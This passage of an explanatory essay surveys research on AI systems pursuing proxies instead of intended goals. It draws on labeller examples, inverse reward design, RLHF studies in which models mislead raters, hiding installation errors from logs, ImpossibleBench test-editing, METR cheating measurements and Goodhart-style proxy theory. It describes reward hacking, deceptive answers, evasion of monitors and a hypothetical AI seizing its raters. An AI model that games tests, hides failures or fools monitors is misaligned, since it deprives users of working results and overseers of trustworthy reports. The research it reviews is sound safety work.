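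DivDis would fail in the same way, because the labeller would mistake the plastic strawberry for a real one and DivDis would keep the classifier that agrees with her. Poor fakes are more useful, because she rejects them and the agent learns that they don't count. But the agent also learns which fakes she accepts as it tries better ones.

### Staying close to the examples

An agent might avoid fakes by producing only things very similar to those people have already approved. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* explains the idea with numbers. Someone says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" fits these labels, but it also includes −1 and 9^999, which are quite unlike the examples. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is narrower, and "prime numbers from 3 to 19" is narrower still. A list of the four approved numbers is the narrowest, but it isn't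 a simple rule and allows no new instances. The aim is a category that is both simple and narrow.

The same page applies this to an agent that must make a burrito that is safe to eat, given examples of five burritos and five other things. The simplest rule that separates the two groups need not exclude poison. Even if the designers add a burrito poisoned with botulinum toxin as a negative example, the agent may still allow ricin. A narrow category could exclude both poisons even if nobody had thought of them, because none of the approved burritos contained poison.

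A commenter there suggests that this just means penalising a classifier heavily for false positives. But the penalty applies only to negative examples in the training data, and the designers may not have thought to include a poisoned burrito. The reply on the page is, similarly, that the data may be ambiguous in ways nobody knows about.

The agent also has to draw its boundary around objects rather than images, since a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one. It can also be conservative about its methods. For example, if every approved strawberry came from a supermarket, it can buy the same brand from the same shop. This might work very well, since supermarkets rarely sell plastic strawberries alongside real ones.

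The approach is weaker if look-alikes are already among the approved examples, as in the 1,000 trials. A boundary drawn closely around those examples may include plastic strawberries and exclude some real ones, such as white strawberries. Arbital also warns that a powerful agent searching for the best option inside the boundary may find a dangerous one that the designers never imagined. It suggests having the agent report unusual steps in a plan so that a person can check them, but the plan's safety then depends on that person's judgement.

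A commenter on Arbital would prefer an agent that keeps a range of guesses about what "burrito" means and makes whatever is most likely to be a burrito, rather than the most burrito-like thing it can. The commenter acknowledges that this requires good guesses to begin with.

### Asking in words

The agent could also describe the possible categories and ask which one people meant. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* illustrates this with the classifier that learned to detect the weather instead of tanks. A person looking at the photographs might notice that they differed in both weather and the presence of tanks, and ask about those differences. A program that asks only about borderline cases might show the user meaningless patterns of medium brightness, and learn only how bright a tank picture has to be.

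Describing the strawberry in words can help because a description can include facts the labeller can't see. If the agent asks whether she wants a plastic object that she would mistake for a strawberry, she can say no, even though she would have pressed the button if shown the object. Yudkowsky therefore suggests describing hypothetical cases from several angles rather than trying them out.

However, the agent has to know which differences to ask about. The approved strawberries may all have been the same size, come from the same country and been seen at the same time of day, so the labeller may lose patience before the agent asks about plastic. Her answer is also a label, and the agent can influence how it is produced. An agent seeking a favourable answer could describe the fake as a strawberry with an unusually long shelf life and leave out that it is plastic.

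A commenter on the same page thinks a fairly sophisticated agent could predict how people would answer, so the difficulty is getting it to care. Someone replies that designers can't rely on this if the agent is still learning from examples what a user is or what a user wants. Both seem right, but at different stages. The agent may ask useless questions before it understands people, then misleading ones once it understands them well.

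### Limiting what the category may refer to

Yudkowsky also considers ruling out categories that refer to the labeller or the button. The algorithm would then have to learn a direct relation between the labels and the object on the pedestal, even though a category that included the labeller would fit better.

An agent that may use only properties of the object might still learn the forbidden category if those properties can be very complicated. It could learn a long list of shapes, colours and textures that covers exactly the objects that would fool the labeller. The list would work as a model of her eyesight without mentioning her.

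Yudkowsky doesn't think this is impossible to prevent. An algorithm might keep everything it learns about the labeller in one part of its world model, or stop adding complexity to "strawberry" once it has learned the category well enough. In the earlier example, it would then leave 141 bits of errors unexplained, even though it could have explained them. The designers would need a complexity limit high enough for the algorithm to learn what strawberries are but too low for it to include the labeller's eyesight, without knowing how many bits either takes. Too strict a limit could also stop the agent from learning what distinguishes a real strawberry from a good plastic one.

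He proposes testing such algorithms with a simulated labeller who makes regular mistakes and a button the agent can press directly. The test phase would add new weaknesses in the labeller and new ways to reach the button, to imitate an agent becoming more capable.

### Goals as guesses about something outside

All of these remedies try to extract the right category from the labels. An older proposal concerns how the agent should regard the labels. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) argued that an AI should treat its goals as guesses about something outside itself, which programmers can help it learn. He called this external reference semantics.

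His point is easiest to see by comparing three goals that an agent might have:

- Produce whatever my memory lists under "strawberry". This agent can succeed by changing the entry to something easier.
- Produce small red fruits with seeds on the outside. This agent has no reason to change the description, but it also has a reason to stop anyone else from correcting it, because a future self with a different description would make fewer of these fruits.
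- Produce what "strawberry" really refers to, which is probably a small red fruit with seeds on the outside. This agent can treat a correction as information about its goal.

The last agent has a reason to stay in touch with its programmers, because learning more about the real goal from them could raise its chance of achieving it. If a plan has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the description and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the plan has an 81 per cent chance of achieving the real goal.

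Yudkowsky works through an example in which an AI wants to know whether a plan is "Friendly", his term for benefiting people and not harming them. The AI imagines 100,000 possible worlds, divided up as follows:

| The plan is | Programmer says it is Friendly | Programmer says it is not | Programmer says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| Not Friendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |

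Before the programmer speaks, the plan has a 90 per cent chance of being Friendly. If the programmer approves it, that chance rises to 72,000/72,100, or 99.86 per cent. If the programmer objects, it falls to 0.10 per cent. If the programmer says nothing, it rises to 95.24 per cent, because programmers are more likely to speak up about bad plans.

The programmer approves 80 per cent of Friendly plans and only 1 per cent of the others, so approval multiplies the odds that a plan is Friendly by 80. But these rates are averages over many plans. If a plan looks so good that the programmer would approve it whether or not it was Friendly, approval should not change the odds. An agent that applies the average error rate to fakes it designed itself will treat fooling the programmer as evidence that it has made a real strawberry.

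Yudkowsky warns of a related failure. Unless the designers define the system very carefully, its uncertain goals may be proxies for whatever signals adjust them. The agent would then pursue the programmer's approval, even if the designers called the strength of a goal a probability.

Programmers can also vouch for themselves only up to a point. A young AI believes that their statements are good evidence because they have told it so. The author accepts that this is circular, but sees no harm in it if the statements are reliable. But if the AI has an independent reason to distrust the programmers, their assurances can't remove it, because untrustworthy programmers would give the same assurances.

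### Treating a reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies similar reasoning to reward functions. In its example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to keep off the grass where possible. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so her reward function doesn't account for lava. A robot that follows the function literally may drive straight through lava to save time.

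Their robot asks what Alice could have wanted, given that she wrote this function for a place without lava. It assumes that she is more likely to choose a function the better the behaviour it produces in training, judged by what she really wants. If w* stands for what she wants and w̃ for the function she wrote, then

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the average value, by the standards of w*, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training. The number β says how good a designer Alice is. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work back from w̃ to the probability of each possible w*.

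Since the training environment had no lava, Alice would have been just as likely to write this function if she hated lava as if she didn't mind it. The robot therefore can't infer from the function how she feels about lava. If it plans for the worst plausible case, it will go around the lava.

The researchers tested this in simple grid worlds. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and 5 per cent of each test map was lava. In one version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The cautious robot headed for the real target, which both sensors identified correctly. Across the experiments, cautious robots entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. Both kinds of robot did worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass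 and targets. The literal robots went wrong because the classifier could mistake lava for a target. The cautious robots had to infer what Alice wanted from the classifier's output, which made it harder to tell where the reward was uncertain.

The two sensors resemble the two strawberry categories. If no fake appeared in training, "it is a strawberry" and "the labeller believes it is a strawberry" explain the labels equally well. A cautious agent would look for an object that fits both descriptions, such as a real strawberry that the labeller can recognise.

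The robot's caution also makes it avoid unfamiliar things that Alice would have liked, such as a giant pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer further questions will be important. The method can also fail if none of the possibilities the robot considers is close to what Alice wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) still assumes that the designer knows implicitly what she wants and roughly achieves it in training. *Inverse Reward Design* uses a simple model of the designer's errors and leaves systematic errors to future work.

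### Modelling the labeller's mistakes

Systematic errors matter as soon as the training data contain fakes. In the 1,000 trials with 20 look-alikes and no slips, an agent could explain the labels in at least three ways:

| Explanation | Labels it gets wrong | Do people want plastic strawberries? |
|---|---|---|
| People want strawberries, and the labeller makes random mistakes | 20 | No |
| People want whatever the labeller takes for a strawberry | 0 | Yes |
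| People want strawberries, and good plastic ones fool the labeller | 0 | No |

The labels are evidence against random mistakes, but they can't show whether people want plastic strawberries or are fooled by them, since both explanations predict the same button presses. An agent that prefers simpler explanations may even wrongly conclude that people want the plastic ones, because to conclude that people are fooled, it needs an account of how they judge strawberries as well as an account of strawberries themselves.

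*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general result of this kind. A person's behaviour doesn't determine which part of it comes from their preferences and which from flaws in their planning. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some wrong explanations are about as simple as the true one and would lead to very bad results. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that someone has to add assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions can't come from observation alone.

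The designers can reasonably assume that a strawberry label is mistaken if the labeller would withdraw it after learning what the object is made of. They can then collect evidence about her mistakes. Suppose she labelled 500 objects as strawberries and 20 of them were plastic. If the designers cut open 50 at random, the chance of finding no plastic is only about 12 per cent. They can tell the agent that the plastic ones they found were labelled by mistake, and it can learn what those objects have in common.

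This too has limits, because cutting an object open only gives another observation, and a better fake might have soft, sweet flesh. The agent also has to expect kinds of labelling mistakes that never occurred in training, including ones its own inventions would cause. An error model fitted only to old fakes could treat the labeller's judgment of a new one as reliable.

### Whether systematic errors matter

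Perhaps an agent can learn some of the labeller's errors without much harm. If one kind of plastic strawberry fools her three times in ten, a classifier that gives each kind of object its most common label will still reject it. Even a fake that always fools her may be so rare that accepting it does little harm.

*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue between two people interested in alignment, debates a much stronger claim by Yudkowsky. He argues that people who rate an AI make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", and that an AI which perfectly learned and maximised their ratings would kill them. One participant asks why a model of human values that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction would be catastrophic. Given a trillion varied examples of happy people, an AI might learn a concept that is imprecise only in ways that don't matter much.

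The other participant agrees that an approximation is fine if it is roughly right everywhere, but thinks that human ratings are sometimes wildly wrong. Even in everyday life, someone who spent 95 per cent of a day at a theme park queuing may find that queues make up only 30 per cent of the memory. The participant expects an AI to learn a reasonable concept of happiness but to pursue high ratings instead, because ratings earn more reward whenever the two differ. The AI might eventually lock the raters into mechanical suits that make them press the approval button.

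The first participant objects that training would punish such behaviour in simulations. The reply is that an AI with an accurate model of its training would know that real people outside the simulation were rating it. To please them, it would leave the simulated raters alone, but outside the simulation the same goal would lead it to seize the real raters. The first participant is still unconvinced, partly because an AI might learn not to hurt people long before it understands how the ratings work, and might then try to keep that value.

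Yudkowsky's claim, as the dialogue recognises, is about what happens if an AI maximises ratings, not whether training on ratings will produce such an AI. Whether a particular error is tolerable also depends on what the agent can do. A robot that can only buy fruit from ordinary shops will rarely bring home plastic, even if it values whatever the labeller takes for a strawberry. If it can also make convincing fakes more cheaply than it can buy fruit, it may make nothing but fakes, even though only 2 per cent of its training labels were wrong.

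## Judges who see only appearances

OpenAI and DeepMind used human ratings to train a simulated robot to grasp objects. People watched short videos of its attempts and picked the better ones. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how the robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The raters had trouble judging depth from the video and rated these attempts highly.

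The training method, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), explains how this can happen without any intention to fool anyone. The agent starts by acting more or less at random. A person watches pairs of clips of its behaviour, each clip one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by scoring each moment of behaviour. The agent then changes its behaviour to raise its predicted score, and the cycle repeats.

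If R(A) is the total score the reward model gives clip A, then the predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))].

If people choose A three times in four, the best fit puts R(A) above R(B) by the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. If they choose each clip half the time, the two scores are equal.

Suppose one clip shows a real grasp and another shows the hand hovering in front of the object. If raters can't tell them apart, they will choose each about half the time, so both clips get the same score, and both beat a clip of the hand waving in empty air. The agent will therefore learn whichever is easier. If a real grasp succeeds in 3 attempts out of 10 and hovering looks right in 9 out of 10, hovering earns three times as much reward. The agent doesn't need to know that the camera or the rater exists, because training turns the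 raters' perceptual error into a proxy target.

More ratings of the same kind would not have helped. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training kept agents from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. This makes sense when the reward model overrates something that people can see is wrong, because the agent does it more often and raters mark it down in the next clips. When the raters are mistaken too, their new ratings reinforce the error. The method also assumes that people choose at random 10 per cent of the time, which allows for occasional slips but not for an error that every rater makes.

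OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The fix was simple, but somebody first had to notice that the hand wasn't holding anything.

### Wrong answers that persuade

Developers train language models on ratings in much the same way, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes a model's answers more accurate or only more convincing.

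They chose two tasks where they could check people's ratings against correct answers. In the first, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five raters, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct decisions.

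The researchers compared answers from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two AI systems. For the programming task, they used unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check what it returns. A program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests available, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

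| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. The raters hadn't become careless either, since they spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

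After RLHF, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more plausible. Their programs were harder to read but more likely to pass the raters' own tests. In one example, the earlier model's program failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3 per cent of the full set. The trained model's program looked better because it passed every test the rater wrote, but it passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set.

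To check the cause, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. Accuracy rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less. This is good evidence that the reward was responsible, rather than something else about the training.

It is harder to say whether the models were in any sense trying to mislead. The researchers tried a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity. The same kind of probe had almost perfectly detected sabotaged code from another model that had been deliberately trained to produce it. On the researchers' own models, it did little better than chance. The models may have had no hidden knowledge that they were wrong, or the probe may have been measuring the wrong thing.

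The models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and the programming result depends on only ten raters. Real raters may also have more than three or ten minutes, though they may be judging much longer work.

### Rating from part of the record

Wen's raters could see the whole answer but lacked the time to check it. In other cases, the rater never sees the relevant facts. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically what RLHF teaches an agent in this situation.

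In their model, the rater sees some observations, forms beliefs about what probably happened, and rates its expected value under those beliefs. If the same events always produce the same observations and ratings are unlimited, RLHF favours whatever policy, or way of choosing actions, has the highest apparent value.

One of their examples is an assistant that installs software for a user who sees only a log. The assistant can skip a difficult installation, try it and let the log show any errors, or try it with the error messages hidden. A successful installation appears in the log whether or not error messages are hidden. If the log is empty, the user can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure.

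Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 2 to the user, a known failure −1, a hidden failure −3, and skipping the installation 0. If the user thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an empty log hides a failure, they will value an empty log at 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3.

| What the assistant does | Real average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.3 |
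| Tries it and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries it and hides errors | −0.5 | 0.85 |

Hiding errors is the worst option but looks like the best. With these values, it stops looking best only if the user thinks the chance that an empty log hides a failure is more than one in three. Lang and colleagues calculated a similar threshold for their own version of the example, and their simulated agents changed behaviour exactly at that threshold.

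The user's belief may have been reasonable when training began. If the assistant rarely hid errors at that point, most empty logs came from skipped installations. Once it has learned to hide errors, every empty log means a failure. A user who knew this would value an empty log at −3 and give the policy its correct value of −0.5. Lang and colleagues show that, in general, a rater who knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly would not be misled. They call this case unrealistic, since such a rater wouldn't need to look at the log.

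Excessive suspicion causes a different problem. In another of their examples, a successful installation leaves no message unless the assistant prints a long log that the user would prefer not to read. Suppose the installation always succeeds and is worth 2 to the user, but printing the log reduces that to 1.5. If the user thinks silence means success only 60 per cent of the time, the quiet installation looks worth 1.2, so training favours the long log. If the user is more trusting, silence looks better, but the assistant can also produce silence by doing nothing.

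Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only two ways for the best-looking policy to differ from the best one. The argument rests on an identity:

apparent value = real value + average overestimate − average underestimate.

The best-looking policy has a higher apparent value but a lower real value than the truly best one, so the rater must be overestimating it more or underestimating it less. They call the first case "deceptive inflation" and the second "overjustification", and a policy can show both. Their definition of deception requires only that a policy systematically produces false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, so the robot hand would count even if it had no concept of belief.

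### Changing what the evaluator can check

One possible remedy is to tell the learning program what the rater could see. It can then treat a good rating for an empty log as evidence about the rater's beliefs as well as their wishes. Lang and colleagues tried this on four versions of their two examples, all versions in which ordinary RLHF had found a suboptimal policy. The new method found the best policy in three, though they attribute one of these successes to luck.

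The remaining failure occurs because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was prepared to hide errors. The ratings therefore can't show how much the user values each kind of success, only the average of the two values, weighted by how likely the user thinks each kind is. A learner could give a very high value to successes with error-hiding switched on and still predict every rating correctly. As with the plastic strawberries, several accounts of what people want fit the same labels. Even where the ratings can determine what people want, the program needs a good account of what each rater believes, which nobody has for complicated tasks.

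In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to improve the evaluator instead. They add a monitor, a language model that reads the complete record of what the agent did. If the monitor finds deception, it must identify the behaviour, cite evidence from the record and explain the connection. A third model, the verifier, checks the claim. Supported claims reduce the agent's reward and increase the monitor's, while invented claims reduce the monitor's reward. The agent and the monitor both keep learning, so the monitor can adapt when the agent finds a new way to mislead it.

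They prove that the agent will behave honestly if training finds the equilibrium of this game and two conditions hold. First, the expected penalty must exceed whatever the agent gains from the evaluator's misjudgement. In the example with the log, the user overvalues the policy of hiding errors by 0.85 − (−0.5) = 1.35, so an average penalty above 1.35 is enough. Second, the verifier must be accurate enough that the monitor does best by telling the truth. A perfect verifier would score the right claim at least c points above a wrong one, so a real verifier whose errors are always smaller than c/2 will still score the right claim higher.

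In one experiment, agents answered questions by searching for information but also had a forbidden tool that gave the answers. Training on final answers alone drove use of the tool to nearly 100 per cent in all three models tested. With the trained monitor, tool use fell to 0.0 per cent, and the agents answered between 38 and 47 per cent of questions correctly without the tool. With a similar monitor that didn't keep learning, tool use ranged from 25 to 97 per cent.

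The verifier mattered as much as the theory predicts. It normally starts with a simple check that the monitor's quotations appear in the record. When the researchers removed that check, their estimate of the verifier's error rose to about c, twice the limit, and use of the forbidden tool returned to 99.86 per cent. But the estimate seems to come from average error rates, and the proof concerns the worst case.

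These models were small, with four to eight billion parameters, and cheating is fairly easy to establish from a record of which tools an agent used. In a role-playing task, where agents deceived a user through what they said, the rate was still between 6 and 9 per cent with the trained monitor. A complete record of an agent's actions also helps only if it contains the difference that matters. A full log of the commands sent to a robot may show that it fetched an object from a shelf, but not whether the object was a strawberry.

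### When passing a test stands for working

Programmers often use tests to decide whether software works. Tests check only some inputs, though a working program does what its users need on every input they may give it. Tests still seem safer than a rater's impression, because the computer actually runs the program. Even Wen and colleagues used tests to measure accuracy for programs, counting a program as correct if it passed all of its unit tests, which numbered 34 on average.

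Normally, a program that works and a program that only satisfies the tests get the same score. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) separate the two in *ImpossibleBench*, much as the CoinRun researchers did by moving the coin. They took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. For example, they changed the expected answer in one test from 2 to 3. In other tasks, they added a second test that contradicted the first. Any solution that passed therefore had to violate the specification, and because the specification took priority, the ideal score was zero.

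One set consisted of short, self-contained problems. The other came from SWE-bench, whose tasks require changes to real software projects with many files. The models had instructions to stop and explain if they found a faulty test. Even so, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected answer was wrong, compared with 2.9 per cent of the corresponding short problems. Across the eight models, the more capable ones generally passed more of the impossible tasks, although the newer Claude models in the test passed fewer than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

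A pass proves that the program violates the specification, but it doesn't show why the model wrote it. In real projects, a test is sometimes more up to date than the description beside it, so a model may have concluded that the test expressed what people wanted. That model would have misunderstood the designers' intentions, whereas a model that knew the test was wrong and satisfied it anyway would be pursuing a proxy. Some models edited tests after clear instructions not to, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding.

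Tests can also reject software that works. ImpossibleBench does this on purpose, but ordinary benchmarks can do it by accident. Before running the experiment, Zhong and colleagues had to remove SWE-bench tasks whose reference solutions failed the original tests on their system. The fault may have been in how they had set up the software, but a model would still have got no credit for the right solution. An agent trained on such tests has a reason to look for whatever will pass, even when it has already found a program that works.

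The problem also affects measurements of AI ability. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long people would need for tasks that the AI succeeds at half the time. It does not measure how long the AI can keep running.

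METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model improved its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallowed. It detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
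|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method gives the first figure, but METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, since it might have been able to do some of those tasks properly. Counting it as success measures how often the model got the score, whether or not it did the work. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Undetected cheating counts as success in all three figures, so they also depend on METR having found the cheating.

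METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

### How far better judging narrows the gap

Raters do better when they have the facts. The correct answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task also came from people, who agreed on them in groups of three to five with no time limit. But unlimited time alone may not be enough. One of the two reward models for that task was also trained on judgments people made without a time limit, and training on it still raised the share of wrong answers that raters accepted by 24.1 percentage points.

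ImpossibleBench shows more clearly how much each remedy helps in software. When the models couldn't see the tests, they passed almost none of the impossible SWE-bench tasks. But they also did worse on the ordinary tasks, perhaps partly because some tests check details that the description leaves out. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored their performance on the ordinary tasks. This worked well for models that cheated mainly by editing tests, such as Claude Opus 4.1, but did not stop other shortcuts.

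Clearer instructions helped too, though the effect varied enormously. The loosest version told the model to implement the specification and pass all the tests, which is a confusing request when the two conflict. The strictest told it to look for faulty tests, stop if it found one, and not shape the code to pass it. Zhong and colleagues also tried letting models report a faulty task to a person, which ended the attempt immediately. The figures below are for tasks whose tests contradicted each other:

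| Change | Tasks | Model | Impossible tasks passed before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to report the task and stop | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to report the task and stop | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

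On the short problems, the stricter instructions did not significantly change models' performance on the ordinary versions. On SWE-bench, the instructions were much less effective than giving models the option to report the task, which only slightly reduced performance on the ordinary versions. That option was much less effective for Claude Opus 4.1.

The fall from 54 to 9 per cent suggests that GPT-5 could usually recognise a contradictory task. It often satisfied the tests anyway when it had to keep submitting solutions. Some of the improvement may come from the extra reminder to look for errors, but part of the problem seems to have been that the set-up gave the model no acceptable way to stop. Averaged over all the models, allowing several submissions raised the pass rate on impossible SWE-bench tasks from 33 to 38 per cent, a larger rise than on ordinary ones, where success went from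 80 to 83 per cent.

Hidden tests prevent a model from targeting a particular test, but they don't necessarily change its goal. If its goal is to pass, it may have no better way to do so than to write a program that works. That may be good enough for a user who needs the program, but it is less reassuring if the same model later works where the tests are visible.

Language models can also look for cheating afterwards. In ImpossibleBench, they caught 86 to 89 per cent of it on the short problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on SWE-bench, where there is more code to read. A developer who relied on such a monitor could therefore see only about half of the cheating.

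METR raises a similar concern about future models. It is somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for people to notice, and that OpenAI found and shared incidents from its own use of the model. If a later model showed far less of this behaviour, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Impossible tasks partly avoid this problem, because a pass shows that the model broke the rules even if nobody can see how. But they work only if models treat them like ordinary tasks, and METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment.

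## When pursuing a proxy makes things worse

Test results, ratings and camera counts can be good measures until someone tries to raise them. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the example of a university department that wants successful research and counts publications. At first, both the research and the count improve. Then people start publishing variations of the same paper, and the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

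Nearly every smile-shape in ordinary life is a genuine smile, because hardly anyone manufactures the shape alone. Counting smile-shapes is therefore a good way to estimate the number of genuine smiles. But suppose an agent can produce a genuine smile with 10 units of effort, or a facial spasm of the same shape with 1. With 100 units, an agent that maximizes smile-shapes makes 100 spasms and no genuine smiles, while an agent that maximizes genuine smiles makes 10.

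The count worked as a measure because spasms were rare, but whether it works as a target depends on how many units it takes to make a spasm. If it took 11, the agent that counts shapes would make 10 genuine smiles. Rarity is weak evidence of how much a thing takes to make, since it may be rare only because nobody has had a reason to make it.

The agent can also make things worse than if it had done nothing. If 100 people each smile genuinely for a tenth of the day and the agent locks their faces in a spasm, a camera records ten times as much smiling, but the genuine smiling stops.

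### Three kinds of proxy

Some proxies leave out part of what people value, as when someone who cares about health counts only steps. Others include everything but give the parts the wrong weights. For example, designers might settle for x + y when the value of an outcome is αx + βy and nobody knows the weights. A proxy may also include nothing people value for itself, as when people care about x but measure y because the two usually go together.

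A small mistaken reward for an intermediate step can keep an agent from ever reaching its goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a valuable goal through a useful intermediate state. Suppose the goal is worth 100 but is followed by about 1,000 steps of waiting, so pursuing it earns about 0.1 per step on average. If the designers mistakenly give the intermediate state a reward of 5, a twentieth of the goal's, the agent earns the most by staying there forever, collecting 5 per step.

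Look-alikes mostly involve the correlated kind of proxy. Someone who asks for smiles rarely wants upturned mouths for their own sake, and someone who wants a chair to sit on can't use a photograph of one. But the classification depends on how we describe the world. If genuine smiles and spasms are listed as separate items, counting upturned mouths gives spasms a weight of 1 when it should be 0.

### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

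Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse proxies that omit some of what people value. They describe the world by a list of attributes, and people want more of each. Each attribute has a minimum, and because resources are limited, beyond some point more of one means less of another. The designers give a robot a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase the proxy's value.

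If the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is provably at its minimum there. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly without lowering the proxy, then use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

The example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy, because the other two are harder to measure.

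Suppose the site starts with 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 18, and that nothing can fall below 0. The best state has 5 of each, a total of 20. The robot may pass through that state, but it will continue until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and diversity and well-being are both 0, a total of 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which the loss has no limit. The condition is that, ignoring the minimums, the set of states that resources allow and that are worth at least some chosen amount is compact, whatever the amount. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leaves the set. Pursuing the proxy then eventually brings value below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

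Neth objects that the proviso matters a great deal. In his example, people care about happiness, x, and beauty, y. Value is x + y, neither can fall below 0, and resources require that

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

The best state has x = y ≈ 3.32, for a value of about 6.64. A robot that maximises x alone ends with y = 0 and x ≈ 4.25. This lowers the value from 6 to about 4.25 if the robot starts at (3, 3), but raises it from 4 to about 4.25 if the robot starts at (2, 2). The example meets the compactness condition wherever the robot starts, so meeting the condition doesn't determine whether maximising x lowers or raises the value.

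People starting at (2, 2) gain only because beauty can't fall below 0. If it could fall to −10, the robot would take it there, giving up 10 units of beauty for about 0.07 of happiness, and value would drop to about −5.7.

Neth also objects that compactness rules out any limit on how bad things can get. With such a limit, every state that resources allow is worth at least that much, and those states extend without end toward less beauty, so the set of them isn't compact. But a proxy can do harm even when there is a limit. If an S-shaped curve maps x + y to a scale from 0 to 1, the robot that starts at (3, 3) still lowers value, from 0.998 to 0.986.

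He proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every best state has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. A robot that drives all the omitted features to their minimums therefore can't reach a best state. Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature starts above its minimum, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start. In that case, the robot eventually leaves people worse off than if it had done nothing.

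| Start | Value at the start | Value after maximising x | Minimal Balance | Actual Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | Holds | Holds |
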